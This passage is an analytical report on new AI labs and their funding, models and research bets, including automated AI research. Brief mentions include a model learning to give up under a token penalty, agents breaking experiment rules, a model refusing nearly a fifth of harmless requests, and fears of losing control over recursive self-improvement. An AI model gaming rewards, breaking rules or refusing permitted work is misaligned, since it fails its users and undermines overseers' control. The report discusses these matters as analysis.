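Publishing and selling early did not prevent the departures. When Tulloch left, the blog was a month old and Tinker had just come out. Three months later, three of the six founders had gone. SSI had published nothing and by November 2025 had lost only Gross to Meta, according to Sutskever. Two companies are too few to show that secrecy helps retain staff, especially as SSI was smaller and Meta may have tried harder to recruit from Thinking Machines. Rivals can also use the names on published papers to find people to recruit.

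Openness more plausibly helped the lab replace people. Chintala had co-created PyTorch, the free software that most researchers use to train neural networks, and had joined before Zoph left. A lab that releases tools is a natural place for him, although he may have joined for other reasons. With Chintala already there, Murati could name a respected successor on the day she dismissed Zoph. The lab released Inkling six months later.

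The type of product may also have mattered. Murati had recruited people who were tired of product work at OpenAI, yet Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz went back to OpenAI to work under Simo, who ran its products. If they wanted their research to be widely used, ChatGPT offered a much better chance of that than a fine-tuning service for researchers and developers.

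## Reflection AI, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, three labs with rival research bets

Thinking Machines Lab publishes weights so that customers can adapt its models, but Reflection AI, in New York, treats publishing them as its main purpose. Reflection uses mostly the same methods as the largest labs and bets that customers will want their own copy of the resulting model. AMI Labs, in Paris, and Ineffable Intelligence, in London, bet against those methods. AMI wants machines to learn how the physical world behaves, mainly from images and video. Ineffable wants them to learn by trial and error instead of from records of what people know.

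### Reflection's case for open weights

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind to found Reflection in early 2024. Antonoglou had co-written DeepMind's Atari paper with six other researchers. The company started with coding agents, programs that write software largely on their own, and announced a broader plan in October 2025.

Reflection AI argued in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* that the internet and Linux succeeded because anyone could build on them, and that AI had advanced through published ideas. It warned that if only a few closed labs had the best models, they would also attract the capital, computing power and talent to build the next ones, and nobody else could catch up. Reflection therefore wanted to release open models so capable that developers would choose them by default.

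Laskin has put the customer's side of the argument this way: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Events in 2026 gave this some support. Anthropic withdrew its strongest models from use when the Trump administration threatened to bar foreign nationals from them, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Customers who have already downloaded a model's weights can keep running it even if its developer withdraws it.

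But this argument applies equally well to Chinese open models, which are better than Reflection's and also free to download. Reflection therefore depends on customers who want open weights but cannot or will not use Chinese ones. American government agencies are the obvious example, and in May 2026 Reflection agreed to supply models to the Department of Energy and the Department of War, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). FutureSearch also lists a planned data centre in South Korea with the retailer Shinsegae, but notes that none of these agreements has a published price.

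Investors have been more definite.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $130 million | about $545 million | Seed round and Series A, as FutureSearch gives them |
| October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion | The company announced the amount |
| March 2026 | about $2.5 billion | $25 billion before the new money | Laskin confirmed the valuation; the amount comes from press reports |

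These rounds add up to about $4.6 billion. More than half of that is Reflection's $2.5 billion, the least certain figure. It comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report of talks, which Reuters could not confirm at the time, according to Fine Day Radio. If Reflection raised the full amount, the new investors got about 9 percent of the company. Its valuation had tripled in about five months, before it had released a language model.

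Reflection grew from roughly 60 people in the autumn of 2025 to about 230 by July 2026, by FutureSearch's count. That is more than four times as many as SSI employs. Much of the difference is due to Reflection's plan to release a complete model, which requires people to collect and clean text, run the processors, write practice tasks, test for safety and help outsiders use the model. Reflection recruited from the teams behind ChatGPT, AlphaGo and Google's Gemini.

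### Beam, and how much of the recipe came with it

Reflection previewed Beam, its first model, on October 5, 2026, and published the weights on October 16 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Meta had released a larger open model, Muse Spark Open, the day before. Unlike Beam's licence, Meta's terms require companies with more than $20 million in revenue to get a separate agreement before they can sell access to the model.

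Beam is a mixture of experts, like Inkling. It uses about 23 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token. Reflection first trained it to predict 23.8 trillion tokens, which took just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia processors. The company then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors, in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks such as writing and repairing software.

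During this second stage, Reflection penalised the model for using more tokens than it needed. Antonoglou warned that a team that does this "naively" gets a model that "will just learn to not solve the task". A made-up example shows why. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens costs 0.05. A model that solves a hard task one time in five, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, can expect:

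*0.2 × 1 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.3*

It would do better to give up at once and score zero. If practice raises its success rate to 80 percent and cuts each attempt to 5,000 tokens, the expected score becomes 0.55, so trying is worthwhile. Antonoglou said this is why Reflection used so much reinforcement learning.

The penalty is also his answer to the objection that Chinese models are better. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, explained that a task's cost is the price per token times the number of tokens, so a model with more expensive tokens can still be cheaper to use. Reflection says Beam answers with a quarter to a third of the computing power that many comparable models use. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm, said early signs suggested that Beam was unusually efficient for its level of ability. But the chart Reflection used to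 make its case left out DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known for efficiency, and Reflection had not yet set a price for its own service.

Beam did poorly on ability alone. FutureSearch reports that it scored 18 on Artificial Analysis's index, ranking 11th of the 12 open-weight models listed, while the leader, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46. FutureSearch elsewhere gives the gap as 16 points and as 29, so it may have mixed scores from different dates. Beam matched GLM-5.2 in Reflection's own tests, but that Chinese model dated from July and its developer had already replaced it in August.

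Reflection released Beam's weights with code for fine-tuning, tools for checking whether fine-tuning had damaged the safety training, and a small helper model that speeds up answers, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). In November Reflection added the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which is about 150 pages long and includes details that most labs don't publish, such as the exact learning rate and how the team decided which ideas to keep.

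To test a proposed change, Reflection's researchers trained a series of small models with it and measured the loss, or prediction error, of each. They had already worked out how the loss of the unchanged recipe fell as they spent more compute, so they could calculate:

*compute efficiency = compute the old recipe would need to reach this loss / compute the new recipe used*

A value of 1.1 means that the old recipe would have needed 10 percent more compute. The researchers ignored differences below 5 percent, because chance could produce them, and kept a change only if it helped reliably as the models grew. Another lab could copy this procedure. The report also describes how the team filtered its data, but Deutscher's list of what Reflection released does not include the data. Reflection is therefore more open than Thinking Machines was about Inkling, but less open than Ai2.

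Safety is a harder objection to open weights, because a developer cannot recall them once they are released. Reflection replied in 2025 that "security through obscurity" does not work and that independent researchers need access to find the risks. It promised to test models before release, and it rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That rating partly means that Beam adds little to the danger from comparable open models, so the standard could loosen as other developers release more capable ones. In Reflection's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests but failed to comply with nearly a fifth of harmless ones. Despite its case for openness, Reflection lets only approved partners use Laser, its tool for finding ways into computer systems.

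### A $6.3 billion lease with a 90-day exit

In June 2026 Reflection announced that it would rent Nvidia chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, in Memphis, for $150 million a month from July 2026 to the end of 2029, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026) reports. The totals are:

*12 × $150 million = $1.8 billion a year*

*42 × $150 million = $6.3 billion over the whole lease*

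Most headlines use the second figure, but either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. Axios adds that this right begins after the first three months. If Reflection could first give notice at the start of October, it had initially committed to about six months' rent, or $900 million. Since then, it has been committed to about three months' rent at any time, or $450 million.

Reflection has not raised enough money to pay for the full term of the lease. Even if it had spent nothing before and had no other expenses, the $4.6 billion it has raised would run out in a little over two and a half years. In July Reflection also agreed to buy $1 billion of capacity from the cloud company Nebius, which brings the total for the two contracts to $7.3 billion, or $2.7 billion more than its investors have provided. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Reflection will be earning $35 million a year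 by the end of 2027, enough to pay one week's rent.

The exit clause lets Reflection stop paying if it fails to raise more money, so it could survive losing this gamble. But SpaceX can leave too, and it might find a better use for the chips because it develops its own AI and rents to Anthropic and Google. Ninety days would be enough to finish another training run like Beam's, which took about two months, but might not be enough for the larger model that Reflection is now training. Moving a half-finished run to another data centre would be slow and expensive.

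Nvidia gains both as an investor in Reflection and as the seller of the chips that Reflection rents from SpaceX. Its $800 million investment covers just over five months' rent. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection, increase its stake or arrange an acquihire, in which it would hire the staff and license the technology without taking over the company (cited in Riley, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*). The newspaper thought an acquihire would probably avoid a long review by regulators. The lab was founded to keep AI out of the hands of a few large companies, and a purchase would make it part of one of the largest. Reflection does not appear to have announced a deal by early December.

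### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun dismissed Vicarious's CAPTCHA announcement as hype in 2013, then led AI research at Meta for more than a decade. He left in late 2025 and started AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) because he thinks ever-larger chatbots will not lead to real machine intelligence.

One of his best-known arguments is that errors build up, because each token a language model writes depends on those before it. If every token has a chance *e* of taking the answer somewhere it cannot recover from, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on track is:

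*(1 − e)ⁿ*

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens would contain no errors only 37 percent of the time. The weakness of LeCun's argument is its assumption that a model cannot recover from an error. Models trained with reinforcement learning often notice a mistake and go back, and they have become much better at long programming and mathematical tasks since he began making the argument.

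LeCun's argument about data has held up better. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in around 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much as the text then used to train a large language model. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, which LeCun considers an advantage because a learner can only find patterns in data that has them. He also points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that language models can pass a bar exam but no robot can do the housework. On this view, progress in mathematics and programming does not refute his argument, because problems in both fields are already written in symbols and a computer can often check the answers.

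AMI's alternative is a world model. In a statement carried by the Singapore Economic Development Board, the company said that its systems would "predict how situations evolve, and how actions lead to consequences" so that they could plan. It uses a design called JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture, which LeCun developed at Meta. Most video generators predict every pixel, including details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. JEPA first turns an image into a summary, *s*, and predicts only the next summary from the present one and an action, *a*:

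*predicted sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)*

Training adjusts the predictor *P* and the network that writes the summaries until predictions match what happens next. Researchers have to prevent the network from giving every image the same summary, which would make the predictions perfect without the network learning anything. A robot can use the trained model to plan. It summarises a picture of its goal, predicts the results of many sequences of actions, and takes the first step of the sequence that ends closest to the goal. It then looks again before choosing the next step.

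Meta showed in 2025 that this can work on a small scale. Its V-JEPA 2 model learned from more than a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings, and then controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. But the arms only picked up objects and put them down, and nobody has shown that the method leads to the general reasoning that language models already do fairly well.

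AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors bought about 23 percent of the company. Smith (2025) reported that LeCun was discussing the same valuation within a month of announcing his departure from Meta. The backers included Samsung and Toyota's venture arm, and the two companies make devices, cars and robots that could use a model of the physical world. LeCun has said that AMI will spend its first year on research and that products are years away, according to Futurum Group's *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*.

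LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the medical AI company Nabla, is chief executive. Mike Rabbat, a former research director at Meta, leads the work on world models. Noqta's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI Labs With $1.03 Billion Seed Round* lists offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore, so researchers can join without moving to California.

AMI says it will publish papers and release much of its code. LeCun's laboratory at Meta did the same, and released model weights too. AMI itself has released little so far by which to judge the promise. In March 2026 LeCun and several academic colleagues released LeWorldModel, a world model small enough to train on one graphics processor, together with its code, but it was largely a university project. AMI does not appear to have released a large model of its own by early December. The company is still in its planned research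 year and has had little reason to hold anything back. Its promise will be harder to keep once it has a result that Meta or Google could use immediately.

### Silver's case for learning from experience

David Silver, another of the seven Atari researchers, led the team that built AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. His later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. Silver concluded that human examples can limit a machine as well as teach it.

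He and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, extended the argument beyond games in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that developers were running out of good human text and that a system trained to imitate people would inherit their mistakes. A machine trained to imitate people 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world through spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one theory to the next by making predictions and testing them with experiments. Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same over months or years instead of answering one question at a time.

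Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that can play millions of games a day. Medicine and economics have none of these, and a badly chosen reward could teach an agent to do something harmful. Silver and Sutton argued that the world is full of measurements that could serve as rewards. An agent asked to improve someone's fitness might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust that choice according to the user's satisfaction. This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because a user may be satisfied with advice that does damage years later. Silver and Sutton acknowledged that people would have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods. They also thought the slow pace of the physical world would be one safeguard, since no agent can speed up a drug trial very much.

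LeCun's objection is different. He thinks reinforcement learning needs far too many attempts to be the main way a machine learns, and has compared it to the cherry on a cake that is mostly learning by observation. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, offers some evidence for both men. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. Beam likewise learned from trillions of tokens of existing data before it began its 100 million attempts. Experience clearly improves such systems, but their success does not show that a machine could start without human data.

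The stated mission of Silver's company, Ineffable, is to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. In April 2026 it announced a $1.1 billion seed round at a valuation of $5.1 billion including the new money, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised the company. The investors got between a fifth and a quarter of the company, about the same share as AMI's investors got.

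The company was then about five months old. Fortune (2026) found in the British company register that Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur, had set it up in November 2025, and that Silver became a director in January, after he officially left DeepMind. By September Ineffable was hiring other researchers from DeepMind, whose owner, Google, had invested in Ineffable's seed round.

Ineffable has disclosed its mission, funding and main investors, but it does not appear to have published a research paper, code or a model by early December 2026. Outsiders can judge its approach only from Silver's work at DeepMind, much as they have to judge SSI from Sutskever's earlier papers. The research plan partly explains the lack of releases, because a company that does not fine-tune a language model has nothing useful to release along the way, and an agent that learns from experience may look unimpressive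 until it works.

### Rival bets with the same investors

Several investors backed more than one of the three labs, so they didn't have to decide which founder was right. Nvidia backed all three, and its venture arm reportedly put at least $250 million into Ineffable, according to Quartz (2026). Sequoia and Lightspeed invested in both Reflection and Ineffable, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, invested in both Reflection and AMI. Nvidia can expect to sell chips for any approach that needs a lot of computing, and a venture firm needs only one of its investments to succeed. Their backing is therefore weak evidence that any one lab's approach is right.

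Governments had more specific reasons. Reflection has so far been a supplier to the American government, and its openness is part of what it sells, because agencies can download its models and run them on their own secure machines. AMI and Ineffable, which have nothing to supply yet, took state investment. Singapore is one of AMI's bases, and Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, backed the lab.

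Two British public bodies, Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank, invested in Ineffable. Sovereign AI (2026), a government fund for British AI companies, described Silver as "one of the defining figures in modern AI". The British Business Bank put in $20 million, Muvija M reported for Reuters. George Mills, an investment director at the bank, told UKTN (2026) that it wanted strategically important businesses "to scale and stay in the UK".

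Keeping a lab in London may achieve little. DeepMind has stayed there since 2014, but Google has owned it throughout. The bank's $20 million made up less than 2 percent of Ineffable's seed round and bought about 0.4 percent of the company, too small a stake to block a sale by itself. The National Security and Investment Act of 2021 already gives British ministers a stronger power, to block some takeovers of AI companies whether or not the state owns shares.

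## Mirendil, Discovery Loop and Recursive Superintelligence, which use AI to do the research

Mirendil, Discovery Loop and Recursive Superintelligence are betting that AI agents can do enough research and engineering for a small team to compete with labs that employ thousands. Mirendil, a San Francisco start-up, reported that a single researcher directing AI agents had trained a large coding model from scratch. Its report came less than a week after Reflection released the weights of Beam. Reflection had about 230 employees three months before that release. SSI also keeps its team small, but because it expects better ideas to need fewer experiments.

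Recursive says outright that it wants to build superintelligence. Mirendil and Discovery Loop talk more about speeding up science and engineering, so they are borderline AGI companies, like Thinking Machines.

### Propose, code, run, judge, select

Much AI research consists of changing a model or its training and checking whether it gets better. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that does this by itself. Suppose the goal is to train a small language model as well as possible in a fixed time. An agent proposes a change, such as a new schedule for adjusting the weights, writes the code, runs the training and compares the result with the best so far. It keeps or drops the change and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment. The system follows many lines of research at once.

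Whether the loop makes progress depends on the judging step. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a small public version, gives every experiment five minutes, so an agent cannot improve its score simply by training for longer. It also uses a measure that doesn't depend on how the model divides text into tokens. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* argues that a trustworthy test of this kind makes the difference between a loop that keeps improving and one that changes without getting better.

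Chance can still produce false discoveries. If 5 percent of worthless changes look like improvements by luck, 1,000 experiments on worthless changes will produce about 50 false discoveries. Repeating each apparently successful experiment would cut that to two or three, but would take more compute.

In June 2026 Recursive reported record results on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model as fast as possible, and writing fast code for graphics processors. A computer can score all three quickly, so they suit research done by AI unusually well.

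Prime Intellect, a start-up that works on open AI, had more mixed results when it set OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents to work on speeding up small-model training. When it asked the agents for original ideas, they could not improve on the starting point. They did better when they could build on earlier work, and seem to have been ahead of the human record until people overtook them. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly for routine checks but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or become stuck on one method. Reporting on a later experiment with 18 models and runs of up to eight days, Prime Intellect wrote that it had no strong conviction that such methods would scale up or be useful in training real models.

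### Mirendil's two rounds

Mirendil's chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, and its technology chief, Harsh Mehta, worked on Google's Gemini models before moving to Anthropic. Neyshabur co-led a team there that wanted to build an AI scientist, and Mehta started Anthropic's effort to automate AI research, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). Their co-founders are Shayan Salehian, who worked on the Grok models at xAI, and Tara Rezaei, a recent MIT graduate and former student researcher at OpenAI.

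Mirendil announced a $200 million seed round in June 2026, led by Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins. SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026) put the valuation at $1 billion. On November 12 Mirendil (2026) announced a $1 billion Series A led by Kleiner Perkins and Clearlake Capital, with Google among the other investors. It did not disclose a valuation, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported $5 billion. At that valuation, the Series A investors got 20 percent of the company if the $5 billion included their money, or about 17 percent if it did not.

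Mirendil published its first results in October, but reports of talks at a $5 billion valuation had appeared in September (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Investors may have seen the work privately, but the public evidence came too late to explain the valuation.

### One researcher and 3.5 months

The October report was about Mirendil-Base, a model for predicting computer code. Mirendil gave the model's size only as a range, between 100 billion and 500 billion weights. The project took one researcher three and a half months and less than $10 million. 字母榜, a Chinese technology publication, reports in *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) that this sum covers the agents' use of language models, the data processing and all the experiments.

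The researcher started with an empty code repository and did not use any existing software for training large models. The agents used general-purpose libraries such as PyTorch and consulted popular open-source projects. They wrote more than 99 percent of the code, including the training system and the programs that prepared the data, ran the experiments and traced the errors. The researcher decided which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, and stepped in at critical points. All the training data was public. Mirendil said it had bought no data and had not used text written by other models.

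To test the model, Mirendil measured how well it predicted code in seven repositories that it had not trained on. If *p* is the probability a model gave to each piece of code that actually came next, its score is:

*cross-entropy = average of −log p*

A lower score is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score zero. According to 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, Mirendil-Base came second to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that scored 0.193, and beat four others, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

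This is a good result for the price, but the test favoured Mirendil-Base, which specialises in code, whereas Inkling also had to learn from images, audio and video. Predicting the next piece of a program is also easier than finding and fixing a bug in one, which is what customers want a coding agent to do.

Mirendil has not shown what the agents contributed, because it did not have a human team attempt the same project with the same budget. Magic, another small lab that builds coding models, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, published in September 2026, that a training run costing about $4 million had produced a model that predicted text better than any publicly available open base model. Magic credited a training recipe that it had improved over time. Mirendil's low cost could likewise be due mostly to a good recipe, in which case an ordinary small team might have done as well.

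A fairer test would start from a known human result. Hugging Face set up such a test for a narrower task. Five of its researchers had spent months building a collection of training data for models that handle images and text, and working out how much of each kind of data to use. Hugging Face then had an agent choose a mixture from the same collection.

"One researcher" also leaves out the other employees who presumably helped to build Lor, the in-house software that Mirendil uses in its daily work to run hundreds of agents for days at a time. Mirendil-Base was the company's first model, so the agents that built it probably ran on models that other labs had spent far more to develop.

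The saving could still be large for a project of this size. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, employing one for three and a half months costs about $290,000. Employing a team of 30 for the same period would cost about $8.8 million, nearly as much as Mirendil's upper limit for everything else. The same saving would be less than 1 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

Mirendil has since turned the model into Fern, which has a context window of up to 10 million tokens, enough for days of an agent's work. In mid-November Lor was open only to invited testers and Fern was listed as coming soon, according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026), so outsiders had little besides Mirendil's own scores to judge by. Two larger versions of the base model were 80 percent and 19 percent of the way through training in October, and they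 should show whether the method works at a larger scale.

### Recursive releases a laptop model

Recursive has given outsiders more to test. On October 21, 2026, it released Flint, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop, and published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* credits "our small team of people and agents" with building it from scratch in under four months. The company's founders include Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, and Yuandong Tian, a former Meta researcher.

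Recursive calls its automated research system the Eureka Machine. For Flint, the system first searched for a design that would run fast on a laptop. It started from a mixture of experts with 35 billion weights, using 3 billion per token, and tried different numbers and sizes of experts. The resulting design has 40 billion weights but uses only 2.5 billion per token.

It then looked for ways to store the weights in fewer bits. Engineers usually keep a model's last layer, which turns its calculations into a choice of token, at higher precision. Flint uses so few weights per token that this layer is a large share of what the computer reads for each one, so the Eureka Machine cut it to four bits as well. To recover the lost accuracy, it trained the compressed model to imitate the full one. Socher said the compression shrank Flint by 71 percent with almost no loss of quality (Constantin, 2026,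 *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*). At 16 bits each, 40 billion weights take up 80 gigabytes, so the compressed model needs about 23, which fits on a well-equipped laptop.

Finally, the system wrote new low-level code for Apple's and Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reported that this code made Flint 55 percent faster on one of its small computers. This report gives some confirmation from outside Recursive, although Nvidia wants to sell those computers.

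Flint solved 89.7 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro v2, a software engineering test, according to *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布* (杨, 2026). Recursive reported that Flint beat every other mixture-of-experts model with fewer than 50 billion weights on such tests. Anyone can download Flint and check these results, but they cannot check how much the Eureka Machine contributed, because Recursive, like Mirendil, did not have a team work on the same problem without it.

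The company's larger aim is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better successor. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of such a process, because it might speed up very quickly. Suppose the first model takes a time *T* to build and each one halves the time needed for the next:

*T + T/2 + T/4 + … = 2T*

If *T* is four months, all later generations would arrive within the following four months. Experiments take time to run, so this sum is unlikely to hold for long, but even a few such steps would be dramatic. Flint is not yet one. Recursive warns that Flint may need more guidance than larger closed models, so it is unlikely to be the best model for running the Eureka Machine, which made it. A Recursive model that made the Eureka Machine measurably better at building the next model would be evidence of self-improvement.

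### Jeff Dean's 43 people

Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all longtime Google employees. Dean and Ghemawat had written much of the software that let Google spread a job across thousands of computers. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' profit. This form doesn't require the company to publish its research.

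Dean (2026) announced the $1.2 billion seed round on December 2 in *Our Seed Round*. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Alphabet and more than 200 individuals, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, also took part. The company received thousands of applications within a day of its launch and held more than 400 interviews in person, many in a café because it had no office. Three of its 43 people have won the ACM Prize in Computing, a major award for early- to mid-career researchers.

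Discovery Loop wrote its own file system, software for distributing work among computers, and tools for coding agents. Dean reported more than 5,000 automated loops in which agents tried to improve the company's models and systems. He also said productivity per employee was at least ten times what the company had seen elsewhere, according to *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026).

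That is a very large gain to get from agents alone. If agents take over a share *a* of the work and do it *s* times as fast as people, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

*1 / (1 − a + a/s)*

If AI systems take over half the work, the gain is less than twofold, however fast they are. For a tenfold gain, they must take over more than 90 percent, including much of the planning and checking that Mirendil left to its researcher. Part of Dean's figure may come from the exceptional people he hired, who no longer have to deal with the approvals and meetings of a company like Google. He referred only to "various metrics", so outsiders cannot separate these effects or confirm the total.

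The company has started to share early results with a few other companies, but Dean has said little about what it will sell. Its valuation is not public.

### The larger labs have agents too

Agents help a small lab catch up only if they help it more than they help its rivals. Anthropic has reported that its Claude models wrote over 80 percent of its code, according to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*. On its alignment research blog, Anthropic described teams of Claude agents that work in parallel, propose ideas, run experiments and share findings, a loop much like Recursive's. OpenAI planned to run an automated "research intern" on 500,000 graphics processors in September 2026. Mehta had begun this work inside a frontier lab.

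If agents make every researcher ten times as productive, Discovery Loop's 43 people can do the work of 430, but a lab with 1,000 researchers and the same agents can do the work of 10,000, still about 23 times as much. If agents replace researchers altogether, the small lab falls further behind, because the number of experiments then depends on compute. Mirendil has raised in total about a seventh of what OpenAI probably spent on research compute in 2025. Mirendil's own report concluded that compute, data and researchers' judgement would replace skilled labour as the main limits on AI development; two of those three favour the largest labs.

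Mirendil's backers reply that it does not have to win that race. In *Investing in Mirendil*, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) of Andreessen Horowitz accepted that the big labs' advantage was growing and thought those labs should keep developing the core abilities of general models. Mirendil wants to sell everyone else the means to do AI research. A company that designs chips or drugs could use agents to train a model on its own data without first hiring a team of experts. This is the most convincing of the answers, because such a company needs a model that is good at its own work, and saving 30 salaries matters a lot to its budget. But a frontier lab could sell the same service, probably with stronger agents. The Next Web (2026) said Mirendil's case was harder to prove than that of companies that apply AI to one field of science, but that the reward would be bigger if it proved right.

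Kleiner Perkins argues that "most AI labs are research organizations that happen to use AI", while Mirendil has organised itself around agents from the start. A new company has no old code to maintain and no existing departments to protect. That could give it a head start, though perhaps a short one, since a large lab can give a small group the same freedom and far more computers.

Dean responded to the point about compute by writing that Discovery Loop was already running experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations", though he did not name those organizations or give figures. Magic's results suggest that a more efficient recipe could also narrow the gap, because making a recipe ten times as efficient has the same effect as using ten times the compute. However, Magic compared itself with open models, whose developers publish at least part of their methods. The frontier labs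 keep their methods secret and may have found many of the same efficiency gains.

Google develops its own research agents, but it also invested in Mirendil's Series A, and its parent company, Alphabet, owns part of Discovery Loop.

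## How money, computing power and staff compare across the cases

SSI had about 480 times as much money for each employee in 2026 as GoodAI had in 2016.

| Company | Main funders | Money raised | Staff | Per head | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoodAI | Its founder | $10 million (announced, 2015) | 30 (August 2016) | $0.33 million | Games, drones | Independent (2026) |
| DeepMind | Venture investors | over $50 million (reported, January 2014) | about 50 (January 2014) | $1 million | None | Sold to Google (January 2014) |
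| OpenAI as a non-profit | Donors | about $129 million (tax filings, 2016–19) | about 100 (March 2019) | $1.3 million | None for sale | Created a capped-profit company (March 2019) |
| Vicarious | Venture investors | about $250 million (reported, by 2022) | 30 to 50 (2020) | $5–8 million | Warehouse robots | Sold to Alphabet (April 2022) |
| Reflection AI | Venture firms, Nvidia | about $4.6 billion (partly reported, March 2026) | about 230 (July 2026) | $20 million | Beam | Reported sale talks with Nvidia (October 2026) |
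| Discovery Loop | Venture firms, Alphabet | $1.2 billion (announced, December 2026) | 43 (December 2026) | $28 million | None | Independent |
| Flapping Airplanes | Venture firms, Nvidia | $1.18 billion (reported, October 2026) | about 24 (October 2026) | $49 million | None | Independent |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Venture firms, Nvidia | $2 billion (announced, July 2025) | about 30 (February 2025) | $67 million | Tinker, Inkling | Independent; four of six founders gone (July 2026) |
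| SSI | Venture firms, Nvidia, Alphabet | about $8 billion ($5 billion of it reported, July 2026) | about 50 (August 2026) | $160 million | None | Independent; one of three founders gone (June 2025) |
| AMI Labs | Venture firms, Nvidia, Temasek | $1.03 billion (announced, March 2026) | — | — | None | Independent |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Venture firms, Nvidia, Google, British state | $1.1 billion (announced, April 2026) | — | — | None | Independent |
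| Mirendil | Venture firms, Google | $1.2 billion (announced, November 2026) | — | — | Fern, not yet on general sale | Independent |

Flapping Airplanes is a San Francisco lab that wants to train AI with much less data. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the lab had raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, four times its valuation nine months earlier.

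Most of the rise in money per employee has gone to computing. GoodAI spent nearly all its money on staff. If each of Reflection's 230 employees costs $1 million a year, its payroll is $230 million, while its lease with SpaceX costs $1.8 billion, nearly eight times as much. Even if SSI put 90 percent of its money into computing, the rest would come to $16 million per employee, enough to pay each $1 million a year for 16 years. SSI's money per employee therefore reflects the computing it plans to use far more than the salaries it pays.

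Labs with the same funding do not all get the same computing power. According to Radical Ventures, labs now find it harder to get guaranteed access to chips over several years than to raise capital. Kahn and Goldman pointed out that the established labs buy so many chips that Nvidia treats them as priority customers. A supply contract can matter more than the amount raised. FutureSearch expects Thinking Machines to have about three times as much computing power as SSI at the end of 2028, although Thinking Machines has announced only a quarter as much funding. Some investors also supply computing power directly. According to FutureSearch, Alphabet is providing Discovery Loop's for the first year. Such help may not appear in the funding total a company announces.

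### Why investors pay for labs without products

Venture funds expect most of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest. Investors cite OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples of such successes. Radical Ventures expects that most neolabs will never reach the frontier but thinks one success could justify a whole portfolio.

A simple calculation shows what an investor has to believe:

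*expected value = p × s × W + q × R*

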